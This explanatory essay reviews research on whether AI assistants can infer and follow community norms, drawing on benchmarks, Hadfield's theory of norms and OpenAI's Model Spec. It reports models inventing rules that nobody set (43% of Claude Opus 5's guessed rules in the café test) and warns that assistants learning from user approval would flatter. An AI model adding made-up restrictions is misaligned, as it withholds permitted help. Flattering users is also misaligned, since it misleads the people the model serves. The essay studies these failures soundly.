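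A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged every reply, including Gemini 3.1 Pro's own. A person who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with 85. In 12 of the other 15, the person thought the reply did follow the norm, so the real scores may be somewhat higher than reported. The overall pattern was much the same when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the replies. A bias towards Gemini would also not easily explain Claude Fable 5's large gain.

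Nobody in these chats reacts to the model's reply, so the test can't show whether a model learns from disapproval. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), did include reactions. Gemini 3 Flash played the other members of a chat and objected whenever the tested model broke the group's norm. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after 84% of objections and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 80%, compared with 58% to 72% for four other models. Models backed down more often after a direct complaint (80%) than after mockery (61%), perhaps because they didn't recognize the mockery as criticism.

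An apology counted as backing down in this experiment, so a model could score well without identifying what it had done wrong. The models also had a strong tendency to use informal names. They followed the norm 99% of the time in groups that used informal names and 64% of the time in groups that expected formal ones.

### Earning a place in a debate

A norm such as deflecting praise is unusual for an assistant but familiar to people, so a model has probably read about it. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) wanted norms that no model could already associate with a particular group, so they used 48 arbitrary ones, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji in every message or replacing "therefore" with the invented word "plok".

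The experiment has one newcomer, run by the small open model Gemma 3 4B, and two established members, run by GPT-5 nano. The established members know the norm and always follow it. Together they discuss 50 difficult multiple-choice questions:

1. Each agent answers the question and explains its reasoning.
2. If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the other two share their answers and reasoning with it. If not, they send only "No response."
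3. The newcomer revises its answer and tries again. After three rounds, the group moves on to the next question.

In the early debates, the newcomer mostly watches the two established members, and in later ones it mostly takes part. Seeing their reasoning makes its answers more accurate, so it can benefit from learning the norm. Like many Reddit moderators, the established members don't explain their refusals.

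The basic newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to work from. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version that used Claude Sonnet also mostly failed to follow the norms.

The researchers then added what they call a normative module, a second model that edits the newcomer's message before the others receive it. They tried four designs:

- **Direct edit** rewrites the message to match the patterns in past debates.
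- **Infer and edit** first writes down a guess at the norm, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares the established members' messages with newcomer messages that they refused.
- **Theory of mind** keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe about the norm.

Direct edit followed the norm most often, 61% of the time on average. Across the four designs, modules that used Gemma 4 31B followed the norm 69% of the time, compared with about 35% for GPT-5 nano and Qwen3 8B.

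Wynn and colleagues conclude that language models need an explicit component for reasoning about norms. But some of the improvement may have come simply from telling the model what to look for. The modules were told to look for a norm or to match the group's patterns. The basic newcomer was told only to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others stopped engaging, with no mention of a norm. In the group chats, one sentence about a possible norm was enough to help Claude Fable 5 a lot.

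The modules were also inconsistent from norm to norm. They followed the norm 61% of the time when it was to insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase, but only 17% of the time when it was to use a word an exact number of times. The lower figure may reflect trouble with counting as much as trouble with recognizing the norm. It is harder to explain why direct edit with Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the norm required that word instead.

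### Copying habits that don't matter

A newcomer also has to tell a group's norms from its members' individual habits. If everyone in a chat uses a smiley face and one member types in lowercase, the group may care only about the smiley face. Wynn and colleagues gave individual members habits like typing in lowercase, which had no effect on whether the group shared its reasoning.

The modules that followed the real norm most often also copied the most habits. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the members' habits involved a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The theory-of-mind module wrote that every message must contain all four. Modules that took account of refusals copied habits somewhat less.

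The paper also reports that many models copied habits more often than they followed the norm. That comparison is a little unfair, because copying any one of several habits counted, and a newcomer could use a word like "side" by chance. Direct edit also had instructions to match the patterns in past debates, so copying habits was roughly in line with its prompt.

Copying everything can be a sensible precaution for a newcomer who doesn't know which behaviours matter, as long as copying has no downside. The researchers therefore added one by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the established members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which would use up about half of the limit. They told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. Psychologists have found that preschool children copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside,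 so a selective learner should have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm.

Instead, accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every module. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. The researchers infer that the models kept copying, because scores fell most for those that had copied the most before. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. A norm is also harder to spot in a transcript full of sonnets, which could have lowered the scores even if the models had stopped copying.

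### Learning from penalties

Disapproval is much clearer in *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) than in *Reading the Room*, where a refusal could be hard to interpret. A model controls one figure on a grid that represents a café, library or other public place. It shares the grid with five to nine other figures, each with its own errand. The model's errand might be to order at the counter and then leave.

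Everyone is subject to the same norm, which is one of 50 arbitrary ones. For example, people may have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or sit in an area that depends on the colour of their shirt. The model can break the norm, but whoever breaks it gets a red cross that everyone can see for one turn. The model also loses 20 points for each violation, twice what it earns for each of the errand's two goals.

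The model has 200 turns to learn the norm and writes down its best guess on each one. It then uses its final guess in six test rounds, three in the same café and three in a place it hasn't seen. The researchers arranged each test so that the shortest route would break the norm. To succeed, a model must finish its errand without any violations.

| Model | Success in the same place | Success in a new place |
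|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually obey these norms once it knew them, so most of its failures came from not learning them. The prompt said that a social norm might apply and that the goal of the first stage was to infer it, so the model can't have failed for lack of a hint.

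People scored 88%, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Fifty people attempted two norms each, so about four people tried each norm. The result shows that people can solve the tasks, but not how the average person compares with Claude Opus 5.

It matters that models must both finish the errand and behave well, because a model can avoid every violation by doing nothing. The researchers also trained simple game-playing programs from scratch on each norm. Without penalties, these programs nearly always finished their errands in the familiar café, but with penalties they finished few and spent more than half their turns waiting.

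### Whose penalties the models learned from

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then changed little, although the models kept breaking norms. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after other figures' violations, and hardly at all after acceptable behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that it mustn't come within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this guess from turn 40 to turn 96, while other figures made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only when it received a penalty itself.

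Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle to learn from other people's behaviour and penalties, but their design made a model's own penalties easier to learn from. The prompt included a written notice when the model had just received a penalty, whereas the model had to find the other figures' red crosses in a picture. Its memory of earlier turns also recorded its own penalties but not anyone else's, so evidence from another figure's cross was lost by the next turn unless the model had mentioned it in its reasoning or its guess.

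This probably accounts for some of the difference, and a fairer test would record everyone's penalties the same way. It doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's mistake, because about three moves per turn contradicted its conclusion while they were still visible to it.

The results on copying are more encouraging than those of Wynn and colleagues. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other figures an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, where the norm was about a door, it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

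GPT-5.6 Sol is much stronger than the models that ran most of the modules in the debates, and a red cross is a clearer signal than silence. The model had also already mastered these norms, so the test may have been too easy. Even strong models invented rules in the main experiment. In Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case, it described a queue correctly but added off-limits areas and a route to the exit. An assistant that learned this way might follow a group's real norm but also avoid many things that nobody minds.

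### Training a model to judge and to behave

Li and colleagues also tested whether training would help, using 33 of the norms to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and the other 17 to test it. They trained one version to choose acceptable moves and another to judge whether other figures' moves broke the norm, a task close to a moderator's job.

The second version, which only judged, became more accurate at judging unfamiliar norms, rising from 53% to 80%, but it still never succeeded when it had to learn a norm and follow it. Judging others and behaving well seem to be partly separate skills, at least in a model this small. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers had first trained the other versions on successful runs. The second version had no such practice and often failed to finish its errand.

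A version trained on both tasks did best, succeeding in 7 of 51 test rounds (13.7%), up from zero before training. Even after training, the models' guesses barely changed in response to what other figures did.

Learning from disapproval also depends on the software around a model. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Reddit communities with five on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post. When someone challenged a comment, the commenter returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The few agents that did return often gave a proper correction or clarification. In a controlled test, notifying an agent of criticism wasn't enough, and it had to see the criticism itself. Moltbook's agents may therefore have ignored criticism mainly because of how the forum worked, though its discussions were also much flatter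 than Reddit's, with fewer replies to replies.

### Invented norms and familiar ones

Researchers invent norms to tell whether a model learned a norm from the group or already knew it. If a model behaves well in a forum for bereaved people, it may have learned from the members, or it may just know how people usually talk about grief. If it starts to write "plok" instead of "therefore", it must have picked that up from the group.

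Invented norms have the drawback of removing most of what helps people in a new group. Someone who joins a forum for bereaved people can guess that jokes about death are risky before seeing anyone make one, because real norms usually have some purpose and many resemble norms elsewhere. A model that has read millions of conversations might need only a small clue to recognize a real norm, but that knowledge doesn't help it infer an invented one, such as a rule that a café's customers must queue in a zigzag.

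The group chats in Winiarek and colleagues' experiment are closer to ordinary life, but the researchers kept only those where a typical assistant's reply would fail. If such a reply is acceptable in nine out of ten real exchanges, and a model gets a third of the remaining ones right, the model would behave acceptably about 93% of the time but score only 33% on a test of only the hard cases.

Models can also struggle with familiar communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 items from 6,919 real subreddits. In one task, a model received a description of a community, a post, and about four real comments, and had to pick the comment that members preferred. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for guessing. The study measured preference by votes, which, as in VASTU, are an imperfect guide to approval. The models date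 from 2025 or earlier.

In another task, models saw a post, several comments and the members' votes, and had to identify which community they came from. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. Without the votes, it kept about 92% of that accuracy, so it was mostly recognizing the subject or style of the text, which doesn't require knowing what the members approve of. DeepSeek-R1, a model designed to reason at length, scored only 29%, compared with 82% for DeepSeek-V3. Lin and Wei see this as a weakness of reasoning models on rigid tasks, but they limited every answer to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have cut R1 off before it finished.

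Models did better in large communities than in small ones. The researchers suggest this is because more text from large communities is available. If so, an assistant would be least reliable in the groups whose norms it is least likely to know already. But small communities also cast fewer votes, so chance has more influence on which comment ranks higher, and even a perfect model would score lower there. Models also did better when given actual conversations from a community instead of a summary, which suggests that they can learn some real preferences from examples.

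Invented norms can also make learning look easier than it is in real groups. In the simulated café, one norm applied at a time and never changed, and every violation brought an immediate, visible penalty. Real moderators miss most violations, often give no reason for a removal and sometimes disagree, so a newcomer could see members treated differently for the same behaviour.

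## How far the comparison with AI assistants holds

A newcomer in the simulated café had to learn the norm by watching what got a red cross. Penalties are also central to a theory of social order by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, which Hadfield and other co-authors have since applied to AI. They argue that no fixed list of values, rules or laws can prepare an AI system for every norm it will meet, because norms have gaps and keep changing. If they are right, a developer's specification can't be enough on its own.

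### Hadfield's theory of norms

Hadfield and Weingast concentrate on why people punish, and why they punish the same things, whereas most theories of norms try to explain why people comply. They define punishment broadly, so it includes mockery, criticism and exclusion as well as fines or force. They are mainly interested in punishment by third parties, people who weren't themselves wronged. For example, if someone insults you on a forum, other members might report the insult because the forum treats insults as wrong. Insulting the person back yourself would be retaliation. When people can count on third-party punishment, even selfish people have a reason to behave.

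Reporting someone takes effort and may start a quarrel, so the theory has to explain why people do it. Researchers haven't settled this. People may have an innate desire to punish wrongdoers, expect criticism if they ignore a violation, or want to show that they still support the group's order.

Members also need to agree on what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast call whatever settles this a classification institution. In a small group it can be entirely implicit, and a newcomer can learn what is allowed only by watching the members or asking them. As a group grows, its members disagree more often and need an identifiable body to settle disputes, such as a country's courts and legislature or a subreddit's moderators. The theory fits the finding that larger communities have more rules, although larger communities may simply have more problems.

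In the Hadfield-Weingast model, members keep enforcing such a body's decisions only if the body has certain qualities, including clarity, stability, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. A body with these qualities can also change a rule without losing support, as when a country makes seat belts compulsory.

People belong to many groups at once, such as households, workplaces, religious groups and online communities. Each group can classify behaviour in its own way, while a wider order sets the limits of its authority. In an example from Hadfield and her co-authors, the US Constitution lets religious groups shun members who dress immodestly, but the groups may not physically abuse children. Similarly, Reddit sets the limits of its moderators' authority.

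Hadfield and her co-authors start their argument about AI from a problem that economists know from contracts. Nobody can write instructions that cover every situation, so people fill the gaps by appealing to norms and laws. Norms and laws have gaps too, and nobody can be sure in advance how a court or a community will classify something new. Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability, and one supplier is accused of not paying its taxes. The instructions don't cover this, and the right response may depend on whether the accusations come from social media or from a court, and on how the retailer's customers and partners would react. Hadfield and her co-authors conclude that an AI system must be able to work out the relevant norms at the moment it acts.

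They consider training on principles worthwhile but insufficient. They also want AI agents to take part in punishment, for example by refusing to do business with a company that flouts the law. Otherwise, as AI agents replaced human business partners, companies would have less reason to obey the law. Such a boycott goes far beyond anything a moderation bot does, and a mistake could be serious if millions of agents boycotted the same innocent company.

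One difficulty for the theory is that an assistant that learned r/fatpeoplehate's norms perfectly would have learned to punish sympathy. Hadfield and her co-authors can reply that the forum sat within a wider order that condemned it. They also borrow Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer who is fair and well informed. Someone guided by this observer avoids conduct that deserves blame, even if nobody would blame them. That would help an assistant on Reddit, where moderators miss most violations and a system that only predicted penalties would learn that most abuse goes unpunished. But the observer needs a standard to judge by, and the developer and the community may disagree about what it should be.

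### What OpenAI fixes and what it leaves open

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks instructions by authority, with five levels that resemble the layers on Reddit. OpenAI's term for an operator is "developer".

| Level | Who gives the instructions | What can override them | Nearest equivalent on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI | Nothing in a conversation | Sitewide rules |
| System | OpenAI | Root rules, or OpenAI's own system messages | Sitewide rules for particular users or settings |
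| Developer | The operator | Either level above | Community rules |
| User | The person using the assistant | Any level above | A member's request |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Any instruction, or the context alone | Reddiquette |

OpenAI also sets defaults at the developer and user levels, which operators or users can change with explicit instructions. Guidelines are weaker because context alone can override them. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

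Root rules are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI also lists red lines for all its models, which rule out helping with terrorism, child abuse, mass surveillance and creating biological or nuclear weapons, among other things. The red lines are much narrower than Reddit's sitewide rules, which also cover ordinary harassment.

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the hierarchy essentially the same. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people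 need protection.

This hierarchy exists partly because OpenAI doesn't want to settle moral questions for everyone. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, if a model obeyed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Reddit could defend its tolerance of odd communities in much the same way.

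OpenAI also had a practical reason for writing down so many defaults. A model could in theory work out the right behaviour from broad principles each time, but OpenAI considered this impractical and likely to make the model less predictable. This is a fair objection to relying on a model's reading of local norms, because an operator can plan around a default it dislikes more easily than around a judgement that may vary.

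The new version moves somewhat towards Hadfield's view. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models to use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. The company also added a default that models follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A new section, "Consider context carefully", covers what a model may infer from earlier conversations, memories and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German technology site, describes its main points:

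- A model shouldn't use information just because it is available, since the information may be out of date or unsuitable for the audience.
- It shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference.
- If something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask.
- A preference it has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or a higher one.

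The last point means that an assistant has much less authority to follow a norm it infers from a group's conversations than one the operator put in the system prompt. Moderators, by contrast, enforce many norms that appear in no rule, and members may feel as strongly about those as about the written ones.

Under the 2025 Spec, quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority unless an instruction gives them some. An assistant would therefore treat a log of removed comments as information about the forum, and an operator who wanted it to follow those past decisions would have to say so.

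OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. In its own tests, the later GPT-5 models had overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. Newer models have since replaced those models, and an overall score doesn't measure how reliably a model follows one operator's unusual rule.

Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October update widened the difference. He regrets that OpenAI removed or reduced passages about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity.

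The comparison with sitewide rules therefore fits OpenAI's document better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's emphasis on character is more like a community choosing a moderator for good judgement instead of trying to write a rule for every case. But moderators of good character still disagree about borderline comments, and a kind person who joins a roast server might not realize that the insults are welcome.

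### The argument from moderation

Hadfield and her co-authors include online communities among the groups that have their own norms, but their case about AI rests on a theory of law and democracy, not on moderation records. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* makes a direct connection between the two subjects, because a community that puts its rules in a prompt is placing them below the model developer's. However, that paper is about models used as moderators. Extending the moderation record to assistants in general takes a further inference, which depends on three premises:

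1. Local rules contain information that a central rulebook lacks.
2. A central minimum catches communities that go wrong.
3. AI systems can learn local rules well enough.

There is strong evidence that knowing a community's norms gives an assistant information it wouldn't get from a central rulebook. Such a rulebook would not mention that r/AskReddit's moderators remove Wikipedia links offered as a source, or that "snitches get stitches" had started fights in one subreddit. But the extra information is limited, because communities share many norms. Moderators nearly everywhere remove personal attacks, and a model trained on 15 subreddits together predicted popular comments almost as well as separate models trained on each one. In most conversations, an assistant with ordinary good manners would already do what the group expects.

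Local information can also be bad guidance. Moderators of r/Games often removed criticism of game companies, and moderators in general remove criticism of themselves. A company that deploys an assistant might similarly tell it not to discuss a product's faults. The assistant would then learn what the company wants, which a central rulebook doesn't include, but not what the company's customers consider acceptable.

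The second premise holds only if the minimum is enforced and well written. Reddit's bans of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown reduced hateful language on the site, but many communities had forbidden hate speech long before Reddit did. The company can also cause the problem itself, as it did when Reddit Answers gave dangerous medical advice, and its mistakes can affect every community at once.

An AI developer can train a model to refuse a harmful request immediately, whereas a platform like Reddit usually acts after someone has posted. But a model can't detect from a single conversation that an operator's customers keep complaining, or that a hundred harmless-looking requests add up to a harassment campaign. To detect such patterns, the developer needs to monitor use across many conversations. If it then cuts the operator off, the operator may switch to another developer's model, much as some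 r/fatpeoplehate users moved to Voat.

The third premise has the weakest support. Given the written rules, GPT-5.2 was right on 57.6% of comments in PluRule, where a system that never found a violation would have scored 50%. Past decisions helped one specialized system considerably and another hardly at all. Claude Opus 5 learned and obeyed the norm in 55% of tests set in a familiar café or other public place. Newer models may well do better, but no system could match every decision, because moderators disagree with one another.

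Whether an assistant follows a group's norms well enough depends on how it would do if it ignored them. Suppose an assistant's usual manner is acceptable in 90 of every 100 exchanges, and the group expects something unusual in the other 10. An assistant that ignores local norms gets 90 right. One that tries to follow them might get 6 of the 10 unusual exchanges right but spoil some of the ordinary ones by inventing norms. If it spoils 4 of the 90, it gets 92 right in total. If it spoils 10, it gets 86 right, which is worse for the group than ignoring local norms.

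This is a real danger, since even strong models invented rules in the simulated café. Tests that contain only unusual norms can't measure it properly, because they include no ordinary exchanges that an invented rule could disrupt.

### Judging a message and writing one

Most of the moderation record is about judging what other people have written, whereas an assistant has to write and act for itself. Moderators may leave a comment up because nobody noticed it or because it wasn't quite bad enough to remove. An assistant that learned to write anything moderators leave up would therefore learn to write barely acceptable comments, as well as the violations moderators missed.

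Li and colleagues' work with a small model trained only to judge norms suggests that skill at judging may not carry over to behaving well either.

An assistant's mistakes can also be harder to undo than a moderator's. A moderator can restore a comment removed in error, but an assistant can't take back an email it has sent. OpenAI asks for extra care with actions like this. The October 2026 version of its guidelines adds that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

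An assistant's job is easier in one way, however. A moderator has to decide about whatever people post, including comments that experienced moderators would disagree about. An assistant that isn't sure about a joke can write a milder one that would be acceptable in almost any group, or ask what the group allows. If it always did this, it would be useless, like the game-playing programs that avoided penalties by standing still.

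### Customers and communities

In the 2025 Spec, a developer is "a customer of the OpenAI API", the interface through which outside software uses OpenAI's models. The developer may be a Discord server, but it may also be an online shop. The shop's instructions reflect what the shop wants, and shoppers had no part in writing them. OpenAI recognizes that users' goals may not align with the developer's.

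OpenAI nevertheless gives developers broad freedom, because it expects those who restrict users too much to do worse in an open market. Members of a badly run subreddit can similarly leave and start another. But leaving works only if people know about the restrictions and have somewhere else to go. If a health insurer's chatbot is unhelpful, for example, a patient can't easily change insurers.

Communities aren't fully democratic either. A subreddit's founder usually picks the other moderators, and members may have no vote. But moderators generally take part in the forum they run, and members can see many of the results of moderation and complain about them together. The comparison is closest when a community sets up the assistant itself, as the groups that tested Botender did. It is weakest when a business writes instructions for people it has never consulted.

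### Hidden instructions and appeals

In Hadfield's theory, members can all punish the same things only if they know what their classification institution has decided and know that others know it too. Community rules usually meet this condition, but system prompts often don't. According to the 2025 Spec, users may not be aware that an operator's instructions exist.

Many subreddits have no written rules, but their members can still learn from what happens to other people's posts. Someone talking alone with an assistant sees only their own conversation. If it refuses a request, they can't easily tell whether the refusal comes from the developer, the operator or a mistake. OpenAI promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour in ChatGPT, but only encourages other companies that use its models to do the same. KIberblick notes that under the new Spec, models should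 give full and accurate answers to questions about how they used context. That would help someone find out why a reply was personalized, though it wouldn't oblige an operator to publish its prompt.

A Reddit user can ask a human moderator to reconsider a removal. A user can also argue with an AI assistant, and will get an answer sooner. The user might point out a fact the assistant missed, but shouldn't be able to change the rule it applies, because OpenAI doesn't want lower-level messages to influence how a model interprets higher-level principles. Otherwise, anyone with a clever argument could persuade the assistant to ignore its limits.

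Even if the person wins the argument, the next user may have to make the same argument again. A moderation team that restores a comment can agree to treat similar comments the same way in future. An assistant's operator could do something similar by collecting complaints and revising the prompt, but only if someone at the company reads the complaints.

Neumann and colleagues recommend that models assist with moderation but leave the decisions to people. This is possible when a tool sends comments to a review queue. An AI assistant makes choices about tone and content in every reply, and no one could approve them all beforehand, so people would have to review only serious actions or check samples later.

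### Private conversations

Many conversations with assistants involve one user and no community, so only the user can approve or object. An assistant that learned its norms from users' reactions alone would tend to flatter people.

OpenAI's update addresses this by separating style from opinion. According to Newsroom America, a model should adapt its style to people's preferences but approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It shouldn't infer that request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. This would also stop an assistant from adopting the politics of a partisan forum just because its members all seem to agree, although a subreddit's moderators might want it to.

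Wider norms still apply in a private conversation. An assistant that follows medical norms serves a user asking about medication better than one that tries to please. Other people may also read the reply. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example from the new Spec in which a user asks for help writing to colleagues about changing restaurants. She has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant, and the message must not reveal it.

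Few people would disagree with that answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples are like this, with so many reasons supporting the same answer that the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

### A harsh joke in two servers

Suppose an AI assistant is available in two Discord servers, and in each one Alex asks it for "a brutal joke about Sam's new haircut". The first is a roast server, where Sam has posted a photo in a channel for people who want to be insulted. The second is a support server for people with depression, where Sam has posted the same photo and written that going to the barber was their first time out of the house in weeks.

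| What the assistant follows | Roast server | Support server |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule against insulting people | Refuses, although Sam asked for insults | Refuses |
| A fixed rule that allows harsh jokes on request | Writes the joke | Writes the joke and may hurt Sam |
| The server's written rules | Writes a joke within the server's limits | Refuses, or suggests something kind |
| The server's past decisions | Writes a joke like those that moderators left up | Uncertain, because there may be no similar case |

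Each of the simple fixed rules fails in one of the servers. The rule "insult someone only if they have asked for it" works better, because it gives the right answer in both without any local rules. But to apply it, the assistant has to know that Sam asked, and it can't tell that without knowing which channel the photo is in and what the channel is for. Some apparent conflicts between central and local standards are like this. Both servers could have the same standard for when mockery is wrong, and the right answer would still differ because the facts do.

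Written rules add limits that a central rulebook wouldn't contain. The roast server, for instance, might forbid jokes about people's families. If the support server's only rule were "be kind", Alex could argue that friends show affection by teasing. Most moderators would probably still reject that argument, given what Sam wrote.

If the support server's operator has written nothing about kindness or jokes, OpenAI's hierarchy gives a less certain answer. Alex has explicitly asked for the joke, while the assistant has only inferred that the group wouldn't want it, and an inferred preference can't override an explicit instruction. The default of following social norms favors refusing, but users can override defaults. The best reason to refuse is probably the new Spec's value of care, which includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected, such as Sam, who hasn't agreed to anything.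 A human moderator would reach the same decision without working out which instruction ranks higher.

Past decisions could be very useful in the roast server, where they might show that moderators allow jokes about hair but remove jokes about illness, even though no rule mentions illness. In the support server, having past decisions might be worse than having none. If members there never mock each other, the log contains no example of moderators removing a joke that does. The closest matches may be jokes that members made about their own hair, which moderators left up. A system that compared only the wording could treat these as permission to make fun of Sam.

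Some limits hold in both servers. Discord's sitewide rules against threats and hate speech apply to every server and to the apps in it, so neither owner can authorize a joke that threatens Sam or attacks Sam's ethnicity. OpenAI's red lines would also apply if the assistant used an OpenAI model, but a joke about a haircut is unlikely to come near them. The privacy principle in the new Spec matters more. If Sam had told the assistant privately that the short hair was due to chemotherapy, the assistant shouldn't hint at this even in the roast server, because Sam invited jokes about the haircut by posting the photo but didn't agree to reveal a diagnosis.

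Sam might also have second thoughts and write, "Please stop, I'm not enjoying this." If Alex then asks for one more joke, a good moderator would put Sam's wishes first. Under the 2025 Spec, a later instruction generally replaces an earlier one at the same level, which makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if the software passes every member's messages to the model as user messages, a literal reading would let Alex cancel Sam's request. The operator of the roast server could prevent this by saying in the system prompt that anyone can end their own roast and nobody else can restart it.
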